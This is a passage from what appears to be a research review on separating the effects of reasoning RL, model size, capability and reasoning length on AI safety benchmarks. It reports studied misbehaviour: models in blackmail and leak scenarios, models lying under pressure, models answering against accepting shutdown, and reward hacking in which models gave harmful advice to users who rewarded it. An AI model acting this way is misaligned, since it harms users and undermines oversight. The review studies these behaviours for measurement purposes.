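| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | +0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists attacks on its refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

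Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability, so a developer could present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. The evidence is strong for ETHICS and TruthfulQA, which test knowledge. The jailbreak tests come closest to measuring harmful compliance, and their correlations with capability were much weaker. With 26 models, the two weakest correlations are compatible with zero.

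### A correlation that depends on the models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by averaging standardized results on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They also gave the models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information, and measured how often each model did neither.

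Across 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with safety in these scenarios, so the more capable models behaved somewhat worse. After the team added 19 models, the correlation across all 40 was −0.16. For the original 21, it was −0.45 when they were rescaled together with the new ones. The 95% intervals are wide, at −0.85 to +0.09 for the original set and −0.54 to +0.22 for the larger one, so the data don't establish that capability makes models less safe here or that the relationship has weakened.

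The correlations within organizations also disagree. The jailbreak column in the next table comes from a test that disguises harmful requests in three ways.

| Developer | Jailbreaks | Blackmail and leaking | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |

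Four models would fall in exactly reversed order by chance one time in 24, so no single entry is strong evidence. But the Qwen row gives anyone working with that family reason for caution, because its more capable models looked less safe on one test and safer on the other.

The audit doesn't overturn the *Safetywashing* result for knowledge tests. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun ETHICS or TruthfulQA, and they found a similar pattern on R-Judge, a test of whether a model can spot unsafe behavior in records of what agents did. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of +0.71 with MMLU. But the audit does undermine the idea that a safety test has one fixed correlation with capability. The share of harmless R-Judge records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU on the first nine models and 0.16 on 20. Jailbreak resistance, which fell with capability in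 *Safetywashing*, had a correlation of +0.08 on 21 models and +0.34 on 41, although the attacks differed too. A researcher therefore can't use a published correlation to correct the results of a Qwen2.5 ladder.

Pooling different groups can also produce a correlation that doesn't hold within any of them. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of −0.47 between MMLU accuracy and attack success rate. After it removed each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03.

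A safety test can also be too easy to distinguish between models. When Wang and colleagues used only one jailbreak, a role-play prompt, 11 of the 22 models refused every request, which would hide any relationship between capability and safety among those 11. When they averaged over three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score. If a study of several sizes of one model family used only the role-play prompt, RL could easily look harmless at every size.

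### Regression on a capability score

The most common control subtracts the change in compliance that a gain in capability would predict:

$$\text{adjusted effect}=\Delta Y-\gamma\,\Delta C$$

Here $\Delta Y$ is the RL effect on harmful compliance, $\Delta C$ is the change in the capability score, and $\gamma$ is the slope, or the change in compliance per unit of capability. Suppose RL raises compliance by 6 points and capability by 0.5 units, and compliance rises by 4 points per unit of capability across comparable models. Capability then accounts for 2 of the 6 points.

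Wang and colleagues used a version of this for correlations. They ranked 19 models on capability, on the jailbreak test, and on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. They then predicted each safety rank from the capability rank and correlated the residuals, which gave +0.72. The two safety tests evidently share something that MMLU and GPQA don't capture, probably willingness to comply. But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so poor tool use may also contribute.

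*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same idea to checkpoints from fine-tuning runs. It predicts each checkpoint's score on an unfamiliar dataset from its score on the training task, then analyzes the prediction errors. An RL experimenter could similarly predict each saved checkpoint's harmful compliance from its capability and analyze the errors.

Results can depend on the form of the capability control. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) studies why pairs of models fail together. Its main correlation was −0.03 with a linear control, −0.11 with a quadratic one and −0.14 with one based on ranks. Several sizes of one model family give too few data points to show which form is right, so the experimenter should choose one in advance and report the others as checks.

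### Matched pairs

A researcher can avoid choosing a curve by comparing two models that are equally capable for different reasons, such as a 7B model after RL and a 14B model before it. In the notation of the grid, with $S$ for the 7B model and $L$ for the 14B,

$$Y_{S1}-Y_{L0}=(Y_{S1}-Y_{S0})-(Y_{L0}-Y_{S0})$$

The gap between the matched models is therefore the RL effect at 7B minus the size effect before RL. Suppose RL raises compliance from 12% to 18% at 7B, and compliance at 14B is 10% before RL. The gap is 8 points, of which 6 come from RL and 2 from size. If capability alone determined compliance, the gap would be zero apart from noise. A clear gap shows that something besides capability affects compliance, but this pair alone can't show whether it is RL or size. A gap of zero is only weak evidence that capability alone determines compliance, because the two effects may cancel.

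In the audit, OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 all had capability scores near 0.8, but they scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 for avoiding blackmail and leaks. This is good evidence that capability doesn't fully explain the differences in safety behavior, although MMLU and GPQA may miss abilities that matter in such scenarios.

Trained and untrained models are hard to match on capability because RL on mathematics raises some scores far more than others. Zeng and colleagues' 7B model averaged 55.2% on six mathematics benchmarks after RL, well above the untrained 32B model's 45.9%, and no untrained model had a similar average. On MMLU, however, it scored 47.0%, far below the untrained 14B model's 63.5%. Researchers therefore have to decide which kind of capability could plausibly affect refusals before looking for pairs.

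### Scoring only what the model can do

Researchers can also remove capability from the test itself. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al.) gives the example of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The popular Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across chat models was 0.96. The correlation for calibration error alone was 0.20.

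*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates honesty from knowledge. It first gives a model a reason to say something false about a fact, then asks about the same fact several times in neutral terms to find out what the model believes. A statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts that belief, so a model that is merely wrong isn't dishonest. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A test that scored only accuracy would have made the models trained with more compute look more trustworthy.

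MASK counts an item as honest when the model has no consistent belief about it. Suppose a weak model has a consistent belief on 60% of the items, a strong model has one on all of them, and each lies on half of the items where it has one. The weak model scores 0.70 for honesty and the strong one 0.50, although they lie equally often when they have a belief. A study of several sizes should divide the number of lies by the number of items on which the model has a consistent belief.

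For harmful compliance, the equivalent is to keep only requests whose harmless version the model can solve, using pairs like Nikolić and colleagues' bomb and unicorn problems. A trend with model size can remain after the items are restricted. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) found that it did for how closely answers follow written reasoning.

The restricted set has to contain the same items before and after RL. Otherwise, a model that solves more of the harmless twins after training would be tested on a harder set at that stage. Keeping only items whose harmless twins every model solves at both stages avoids this, but leaves mostly easy items and may leave very few. With 20 items and a compliance rate of 20%, the standard error is 9 percentage points.

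### Capability is partly a result of the training

A deeper problem with all three controls is that they hold capability fixed, although reasoning RL is supposed to raise it. Capability may then affect how a model handles harmful requests, which would make it a *mediator*, a variable on the causal path from the treatment to the outcome. Holding a mediator fixed blocks that path, so the adjusted effect leaves out any change that RL causes by making the model more capable.

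*How Dangerous Is Obesity?* describes the same mistake in medicine. Some studies control for diabetes when estimating how obesity affects the risk of death. But obesity causes diabetes, which raises that risk, so controlling for it removes part of the effect being measured. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for variables that the treatment affects "almost always a bad idea".

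The adjusted effect can be larger than the total effect, as the title of *Not always towards the null* indicates. Suppose RL directly weakens refusals, raising compliance with harmful requests by 6 points, while the gain in capability helps the model recognize those requests and lowers compliance by 4. The total effect is +2 and the adjusted effect is +6. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs the total effect, while the adjusted effect matters for studying why refusals change.

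Adjusting for capability can also make RL appear to affect safety when it doesn't. A 7B model that needed RL to reach a certain capability score probably had weaker pretraining than a 14B model that reached it without RL. If better pretraining also makes refusals more reliable, the 7B model will comply with harmful requests more often than the 14B model even if RL had no effect on its refusals. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) warns that adjusting for a mediator can cause this kind of error, known as collider bias. The matched pair is especially prone to it because the researcher chooses two models that reached the same score by different routes.

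When estimating the effect of RL, it is much safer to adjust for capability measured before RL than after, because RL can't have changed the earlier measurement. Capability before RL can also help explain why one model size responds more than another. But it is a result of model size, so adjusting for it when estimating the effect of size can remove part of that effect.

### Size and capability barely separate on a short ladder

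Even a researcher who wants the adjusted effect may not have the data to estimate it. When two predictors in a regression have a correlation of $r$, the variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

compared with uncorrelated predictors. At $r=0.95$ the factor is 10.3, so standard errors are 3.2 times as large, and an uncertainty of 2 points becomes 6.4. This is a realistic value. Among the base models in *Safetywashing*, capability and pretraining compute had a rank correlation of 0.965, and on a ladder with equal pretraining text, compute rises in proportion to size. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, report separate correlations for size and capability, which have the same sign in all three of their environments.

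With two sizes, the grid has only four average compliance rates, and the regression already uses four coefficients: a starting level, a size effect, an RL effect and an interaction. The slope for capability therefore can't be estimated from those averages. Extra training seeds add some variation in capability within each cell, but accuracy usually differs by a point or less between seeds, and much of that difference is noise. As a result, Cho and colleagues' comparison of 7B and 32B models can't be adjusted for capability using its own data.

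Adding models whose size and capability don't rise together helps more. OLMo 2's intermediate pretraining checkpoints are the same size as the finished model but less capable, and other families reach a given capability at a different size. However, the correlations within organizations suggest that the slope may not carry over from one family to another.

### Reporting total and adjusted effects

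A study should report the total effect and the adjusted effect side by side, with the total effect as the main result. The capability score used for the adjustment should exclude benchmarks from the domain of the RL training. GSM8K and MATH are two of the 12 benchmarks in the *Safetywashing* score, so mathematics RL would raise that score even if the model had improved at nothing else. Adjusting for it would partly adjust for the amount of RL. For mathematics RL, a better score would combine reading comprehension, commonsense questions and the non-mathematical parts of MMLU. The experimenter should take the benchmark weights from models outside the study and keep them fixed.

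The test format needs the same care, because much of Qwen2.5-14B's MMLU gain in Zeng and colleagues' training probably came from learning to answer in a usable form. Including worked examples at both stages keeps better formatting from being counted as better general capability.

A few model sizes aren't enough to estimate the slope reliably, so the experimenter can show results for a range of slopes. In a hypothetical example, RL raises the capability score by 0.2 units at 7B and 0.6 at 32B.

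| Assumed slope (points of compliance per unit of capability) | RL effect at 7B | RL effect at 32B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total effect) | +4 | +9 | +5 |
| +5 | +3 | +6 | +3 |
| +10 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| −5 | +5 | +12 | +7 |

The RL effect stays positive at both sizes for every slope in the table, so capability gains within this range can't fully explain the loss of refusals. However, the interaction between RL and model size shrinks to one point at a slope of +10 and disappears at +12.5, so whether RL damages the larger model more for reasons other than capability depends on a slope that the ladder can't measure.

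## Comparing a small model that thinks long with a large one that thinks briefly

A model's performance depends on how long it reasons before answering as well as on its size. A 7B model that writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning may solve more problems than a 32B model that writes 500, and it may also use more compute. Anyone choosing between released models can trade size for reasoning length, so researchers comparing safety across sizes need to report how long each model reasoned. Otherwise, a difference in harmful compliance could come from either size or reasoning length.

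The usual remedy is to compare models at matched compute, which requires an estimate of what each answer costs.

### The cost of one answer

As in the estimate of pretraining cost, running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or $2N$ in all. (In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, $N$ counts only those.)

Attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones, adds a cost that grows with length. In each layer, comparing a new token with the $t$ tokens so far takes about $2dt$ operations, where $d$ is the model's width, and combining information from them takes another $2dt$. Summed over $\ell$ layers and $T$ tokens, this comes to about $2\ell dT^2$, so an answer costs

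$$C \approx 2NT + 2\ell d\,T^2$$

If we leave out attention, a 7B model uses 1.12 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 8,000 tokens, and a 32B model can write 1,750 tokens with the same compute. Given the models' dimensions (28 layers and a width of 3,584 for Qwen2.5-7B, 64 layers and a width of 5,120 for Qwen2.5-32B), attention adds 11% to the 7B model's compute but only about 2% to the 32B model's, because the 32B model's answer is much shorter. With attention included, the 32B model can write about 1,910 tokens for the same total. If the 7B model writes 32,000 tokens, the equivalent for the 32B model rises from 7,000 to about 9,300 when attention is included, so leaving it out underestimates how much the large model can write by more as the chains get longer.

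Reading a prompt takes as many operations per token as writing, so with a prompt of $P$ tokens, $T$ becomes $P+T$ in both terms. This makes little difference for most StrongReject requests, which are short. But with a 2,000-token prompt, the 32B model's allowance falls from about 1,910 tokens to about 440. Longer prompts, such as jailbreaks filled with examples or long documents given to an agent, can use up the large model's whole budget before it writes anything.

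Compute can also be used to sample several answers. One 8,000-token answer from a 32B model takes about as much compute as four or five of the same length from a 7B model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues against treating these uses of compute as interchangeable. It distinguishes between extending one chain of reasoning, sampling several complete answers and combining them, and searching over unfinished answers. It also evaluates the whole inference system rather than the model alone.

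When a model samples several answers, the method of combining them can matter more for safety than the amount of compute. If a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, four independent samples have a 34% chance of including at least one harmful answer. A user who sees all four samples is therefore more likely to see a harmful answer than a user who sees only one sample, while a majority vote would almost always return a refusal.

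### Six things to hold equal

Matching the number of operations is only one way to compare the models. Matching the number of tokens is the easiest to arrange, but it gives a 32B model over four times the compute of a 7B model.

Giving both models equal time produces a different comparison from giving them equal operations. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the speed of a 1.5B and an 8B reasoning model on one GPU. On StrongReject prompts, the small model wrote 71.6 tokens per second and the large one 31.0. In the 33 seconds that the 8B model needs for 1,024 tokens, the 1.5B model writes about 2,360, whereas equal operations would allow it about 5,460. A GPU that answers one request at a time spends much of its time on fetching weights and other overhead, so speed doesn't fall in proportion to model size. The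 ratio between the two speeds would be different on a busy server that handles many requests together.

Memory depends mostly on the weights. At two bytes per parameter, they take 14 GB for a 7B model and 64 GB for a 32B model, however briefly the larger model reasons. Someone with a 24 GB graphics card can't run the 32B model without quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). Balaji and colleagues' 8-bit version of the 1.5B model also ran 50% faster on StrongReject. They quantized only the weights, so the number of operations stayed essentially the same, and a comparison at equal operations would not show the speedup.

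If the two models are compared at equal cost in money, the comparison depends on what a provider charges per token, which includes its profit and can change suddenly. They can also be compared at equal accuracy, by choosing how long each one thinks so that both score the same on some benchmark. This suits a user who needs a certain level of performance and wants the safest way to get it.

The next table uses an invented example to show how the choice can reverse a result. The 7B model writes 8,000 tokens and complies with 14% of harmful requests, while the 32B model complies less often the longer it reasons.

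| Held equal | Tokens from the 32B model | Its harmful compliance | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 8,000 | 9% | 32B |
| Time | 3,300 | 12% | 32B |
| Money | 2,700 | 13% | 32B |
| Operations | 1,900 | 16% | 7B |
| Accuracy | 600 | 19% | 7B |
| Memory | Does not fit | – | – |

Which of two reasoning methods looks better can depend on whether the comparison fixes the number of chains of thought or the number of tokens. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using several chains to answer a mathematics or science question. Majority voting waits for every chain to finish, while the paper's method takes the answer from the first chain to finish and stops the rest. With the same number of chains, voting overtook the first-to-finish method in three of four models as that number grew.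 But the first-to-finish method uses fewer tokens per question. On a 49B model, it reached 57% accuracy with about 60% of the tokens that voting needed.

Matching compute can also leave the large model with too few tokens to finish. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two 32B reasoning models with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, the DeepSeek-R1 32B model scored 37.8% with 2,000 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. If a 7B model gets 8,000 tokens, the same compute gives a 32B model 1,900, which leaves a model like this far below its best. A low score at that budget may mostly reflect interrupted reasoning, which is a poor guide to how a large model trained to be brief behaves.

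### Adding the cost of training

So far the costs cover only running the models. A developer deciding which model to train should also count the training, spread over the number of answers $Q$ that the model will give:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{answer}} + \frac{6ND + C_{\text{RL}}}{Q}$$

With 18 trillion pretraining tokens, a 32B model takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ more operations to pretrain than a 7B model. Ignoring attention, the 7B model with its 8,000-token answers uses less total compute whenever the number of answers $Q$ is below about 24 billion, even if the 32B model wrote nothing. At 100 billion answers, the 32B model can write about 1,330 tokens per answer before it uses more total compute than the 7B model, and this limit approaches 1,750 as the number of answers grows.

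*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes pretraining compute and repeated sampling together. As the title indicates, a developer who plans to sample many answers should overtrain the model, meaning train it on more text than would be best if pretraining were the only use of compute.

Reasoning RL usually adds little to this total. Zeng and colleagues trained on eight answers to each of 1,024 problems per round. If answers averaged 1,000 tokens, 100 of these rounds on a 7B model would take about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, counting $2N$ per token to generate the answers and $6N$ to learn from them. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for pretraining. But someone who downloads a pretrained model doesn't have to repeat the pretraining, and if they need only a million answers of 8,000 tokens each, the RL adds about 40% to the compute per answer.

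### How researchers set the length

Every method of changing how long a model reasons also changes something else, and these side effects may be larger for refusals than for mathematics.

Many commercial models have an effort setting. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) used low, medium and high for GPT-5 and o3-mini, while Grok-3 mini offers only low and high. Developers don't publish exactly what these settings do, so "high" may change more than how long the model reasons, and one company's "medium" may not match another's.

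Researchers can also request a certain length in the prompt. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, combined phrases such as "think harder" with a maximum number of tokens. The models' output lengthened only modestly as the requested budget grew, so the researchers plotted their results against the number of tokens generated. A matched-compute study has to do the same, because the compute used depends on that number.

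Researchers can directly shorten or prolong an open model's reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a technique for this called budget forcing, which was applied to s1-32B. To shorten the reasoning, the researcher waits until the model reaches a limit and then inserts the marker that ends it. To prolong the reasoning, they block that marker and append the word "Wait".

A cap on reasoning length forces the model to answer before it has finished reasoning. On a harmful request, it may stop the reasoning just before the model would have decided to refuse. A cap could also make a model look safer by removing the end of the reasoning chain, where Gao and colleagues argue that unsafe content builds up. They infer this from correlations between summary scores for 19 models, so the claim needs a direct check of where the unsafe passages occur.

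Appending "Wait" to extend a model's reasoning also suggests that something in the reasoning so far is wrong. This may prompt the model to reconsider a decision to refuse or to comply. If compliance changes, the cause may be the word rather than the extra reasoning. A second set of runs with a neutral phrase would help separate the two effects.

Balaji and colleagues used models trained with RL to control the length of their reasoning. Each prompt ends with an instruction to think for a given number of tokens, and the RL penalizes the model for missing the target. This gives the researcher good control over length, but it also changes the model's weights, so a study that trains its models this way no longer measures the effect of the original recipe alone.

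The least intrusive method is to sample several answers and compare the shorter ones with the longer ones. Hassid and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question. On three mathematics competitions, the 49B model's answers with the shortest reasoning chains were right 63.4% of the time, and those with the longest only 28.9%. But a model may write more because it is stuck, so cutting chains short might not double accuracy. Similarly, if a model stops reasoning about a harmful request as soon as it decides to refuse, its short chains will look safer even if length has no effect on the decision.

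Forced and natural variation in reasoning length can give quite different results. Gema and colleagues asked models to count two objects in prompts full of irrelevant mathematics. On the prompts with the most distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest natural answers to 30% for its longest. No such drop appeared when they asked the same model to reason for longer.

### Reasoning length after RL

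Letting every model reason without a length limit may not avoid these problems, because a model's natural reasoning length is partly a result of the training under study. DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, for example, grew longer during its training. Hassid and colleagues tested two 32B models that were both built on Qwen2.5 but trained differently. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-AI's distilled model averaged about 11,200 tokens of reasoning, and QwQ-32B, which had reasoning RL, averaged about 14,700.

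RL can therefore affect compliance through reasoning length, just as it can through capability. Suppose a 7B model writes 400 tokens and complies with 10% of harmful requests before RL, and writes 3,000 tokens and complies with 18% afterward. If the trained model complies with 13% when capped at 400 tokens, RL raises compliance by 8 points in normal use and by 3 points at equal length. The other 5 points come from the longer reasoning or from some other effect of the cap.

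RL can also change whether extra reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. In the untrained model, accuracy fell sharply as reasoning got longer. After standard RL, it fluctuated without a clear gain. With rewards for the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose to 76.5%, and adding a penalty for overthinking raised it to 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens. These chains are much shorter than a mathematics model's, but the result suggests that a length trend in one RL-trained model may not hold under another training recipe.

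### What length and size do to safety scores

Gema and colleagues ran 15 multiple-choice tests of models' attitudes relevant to AI safety. In a typical question from the test they analyzed most closely, the model reads that its developers plan to unplug it and is asked whether it is okay with that. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it stayed between 71% and 72%.

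This is weak evidence of a general effect. The researchers chose the shutdown test because it had the clearest trend, and most of the other tests gave flat or noisy results. The questions also measure what a model says about itself, which may have little to do with whether it would help someone commit a crime. On tests of willingness to accept changes to their goals, several models did worse with some reasoning than with none, then leveled off as reasoning increased further. Switching reasoning off may therefore change more than shortening it does, so "brief" reasoning should not automatically mean none.

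The study tested models on tasks, taken from an earlier competition, on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and longer reasoning caused hardly any decline in performance. Longer reasoning and more parameters apparently lead to different mistakes, so a small model with a long chain of thought may not behave like a large model even when the two are equally accurate.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at both size and length. They asked how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies from one attempt to the next, using

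$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

with both quantities summed over the questions. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an incoherence of 0. A model that picks the right option 60% of the time and one particular wrong option otherwise has an incoherence of 0.6 if squared error is the measure.

They sampled at least 30 answers per question from Qwen3 models of up to 32B and from three commercial models. Incoherence rose with reasoning length on science questions, programming tasks and the same kind of safety questions that Gema and colleagues used. On science questions, the trend was almost identical at every Qwen3 size. On a general knowledge test, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.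 In a regression on reasoning length and model size, length was a much better predictor of incoherence.

Some of this reflects difficulty, since models reason for longer about hard questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half was about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. Raising the official reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered incoherence in most of the commercial models. Whether longer reasoning comes with more or less incoherence can thus depend on how the researcher varies length.

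A model can be incoherent without being dangerous, and a consistently harmful model would score 0 on incoherence. Experimenters may need to take more samples per request from a small model that reasons at length. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number, so using part of a small model's compute for extra samples might help more than using it for a longer chain.

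Accuracy rises more steeply with size in Qwen3's thinking mode than in the instruction-tuned models. The paper also describes this as a multiplicative interaction between RL and size, but it is not good evidence for one. The researchers scored the instruction-tuned models from the probabilities of the answer options, without letting them write anything, while the thinking models wrote long chains of thought, so the two groups used very different amounts of compute. The smaller Qwen3 models also learned to reason largely through distillation rather than RL.

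Qwen3 lets a user switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights, and Gao and colleagues used this to compare the two modes on their set of harmful requests. Reasoning made the 0.6B model's answers riskier. It lowered risk and raised refusals in the middle sizes, then raised risk again in the largest model, at 235B. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to very capable models tending to help with anything.

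Ordering the models by compute per token instead of total parameters removes the apparent reversal at the largest scale. The 235B model is a mixture of experts that uses only 22 billion parameters per token, so each token takes fewer operations than in the ordinary 32B model. With reasoning on, its answers had an average risk of 20.7 out of 100, compared with 4.3 for the 32B. The safest model in the study, which scored 3.2, was another mixture of experts that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. It takes fewer operations per token than the ordinary 4B, which scored 11.0. Differences in training between the models seem at least as likely an explanation as scale.

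Balaji and colleagues come closest to comparing safety on a fixed budget. They trained their 1.5B and 8B models on prompts from SafeChain, using a classifier for the safety reward, then tested them on 60 StrongReject prompts with target lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. Longer reasoning made the answers safer at both sizes. This result is encouraging for models trained this way, but it is little evidence about models whose RL rewarded only correct mathematics.

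Storing the weights in 8 bits lowered the share of safe answers by 3 to 7 percentage points. With 60 prompts, that is two to four answers, which could easily be noise. Storing them in 4 bits lowered the share of safe answers at 512 tokens from 40% to 10%, which is much less likely to be noise.

The paper measures its time budget in seconds. The 8-bit 1.5B model with 2,048 tokens was about as safe as the 16-bit version with 1,024. The paper calls their times similar, but the 8-bit model took 19.1 seconds and the 16-bit version took 14.9. For the 8B model, the paper reports a saving of 16.4% at 2,048 tokens, but its published speeds imply about 31%. Each comparison is between two precisions of the same model, so none tests the 1.5B model against the 8B with equal time.

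| Study | What varies | What the comparison holds equal |
|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues | Length | Weights, within each model |
| Hägele and colleagues | Length and size | Weights when length varies; no compute matching |
| Gao and colleagues | Reasoning on or off, and size | Weights when the mode changes; no compute matching |
| Balaji and colleagues | Length, size and precision | Roughly time, between precisions of one model |
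| Hassid and colleagues | Number and choice of chains (accuracy only) | Number of chains, tokens or time |

None of the four safety studies gives a small and a large model the same number of operations. They also don't compare models before and after one RL recipe.

### Running the comparison on a size ladder

An experimenter with a trained ladder could fill this gap without more training. They would test each model on the same harmful requests at several lengths, record the tokens it actually wrote, convert them to operations, and plot harmful compliance against cost. If $Y(C)$ is compliance at a cost of $C$ operations per answer, the interaction at matched compute is

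$$\big[Y_{L1}(C)-Y_{L0}(C)\big]-\big[Y_{S1}(C)-Y_{S0}(C)\big]$$

with the same subscripts as in the original grid.

This comparison requires a compute budget at which all four models can produce a sensible answer, and there may not be one. An instruction-tuned 7B model might write at most 600 tokens before RL. With the same compute, a 32B model could write about 130, which is hardly enough for a chain of thought. A 7B model would have to write about 28,000 tokens to use as much compute as a 32B model does in 8,000, and forcing the models to continue that far before RL would probably produce repetition.

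It may therefore be possible to match compute only between the trained models. That comparison still shows which size is safer for a given amount of compute after RL, but not how much of the difference RL caused. To measure the effect of RL, it is better to compare each model at its natural reasoning length before and after training, and to report the compute used alongside the compliance rate. Running the trained model with its reasoning capped at its length before RL can then show how much of the change remains without the extra reasoning.

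## What happens when the reward can be exploited

In the experiments so far, the reward mostly depended on correct answers that a program could check, and any change in harmful compliance was a side effect. Other rewards reinforce bad behavior directly. For example, if a judge model scores answers by how much a user would like them, the model being trained can raise its reward by telling users what they want to hear. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

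Three studies from 2026 used one GRPO recipe to train models of several sizes with rewards that were higher for some bad answers than for good ones. Whether large models exploited the reward more than small ones did depended heavily on the flaw in it. Because the rewards were flawed, these studies can't show how much mathematics RL weakens refusals.

### Chatbots whose users want bad advice

Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 instruction-tuned models from 0.5B to 14B parameters to talk to simulated users. Half the users were *gameable*, meaning they gave high ratings to answers that would harm them in the long run. The other half preferred responsible or balanced answers. The model's prompt contained clues about which kind of user it was talking to, so the model could learn to give bad advice only to the users who would reward it.

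The experiment had three environments. In Therapy Talk, the model is a therapy chatbot for a user with an existing problem, such as heavy drinking. The prompt lists the user's character traits, which for a gameable user include being easily persuaded. In Action Advice, the model is a general chatbot, and the user is considering a risk for the first time. For example, a graduate with a family history of addiction wonders whether drinking would help at work. Only the user's wording indicates whether they want approval. In Political QA, the bad behavior is adopting the user's politics, and the user's wording indicates how firmly they hold those views.

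Each run lasted 300 steps, with two prompts per step and five answers per prompt. Every model had three seeds in each environment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 mini separately scored how harmful each answer was, so a high rating from Llama was not enough to make a model appear safe.

The researchers measured exploitation as the average harm score for gameable users minus the average for other users, and reported the largest gap reached during training. This gap captures selective exploitation, but a model that encouraged everyone to drink would score zero. Using the maximum also makes a model with erratic scores look worse than a steady one.

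| | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue to what the user wants | Stated character traits | Wording | Wording |
| Correlation of size with exploitation | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| Correlation of capability with exploitation | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Correlation of size with exploitation before RL | −0.54 | −0.49 | −0.43 |
| Correlation of size with highest reward reached | +0.36 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
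| Share of reward variance that harmfulness explains | 5% | 29% | 65% |

After RL, larger models exploited users less in Therapy Talk and more in Action Advice and Political QA. Before RL, exploitation was negatively correlated with model size in all three environments, though none of these correlations was statistically significant. This suggests that training reversed the size trend in Action Advice and Political QA. The figures before and after are not strictly comparable, because the earlier ones come from 100 answers per model and the later ones are maximums over the whole training run.

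The Therapy Talk and Action Advice results barely depend on any one model, but the Political QA result is less reliable. When the researchers left out one model at a time, the correlation with size ranged from 0.12 to 0.56, yet they report 0.72 for all 11 models. The leave-one-out values should normally fall on both sides of the full result, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

The correlations also pool five model families: Qwen1.5 (five sizes), Gemma 1.1 and Llama 2 (two each), and Llama 3 and Yi (one each). Each developer did its own safety training, so some of the apparent effect of size could be due to which families the large models belong to. Only the Qwen1.5 models allow a comparison across more than two sizes within one family.

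Among those sizes, the 7B and 14B models exploited Therapy Talk users much less than the small ones did. But the 4B model's gap stayed flat for the first half of training, then rose past those of the 0.5B and 1.8B models. An experimenter who stopped after 150 steps would have grouped it with the safe models.

### Why the size trend reverses

In Therapy Talk, a model could earn a high rating without encouraging the user. Among the highest-reward answers, those from larger models were much less harmful. The simulated user gave low ratings to cautious boilerplate and higher ratings to questions and a warm tone, and a capable model can be warm and engaging without recommending a drink.

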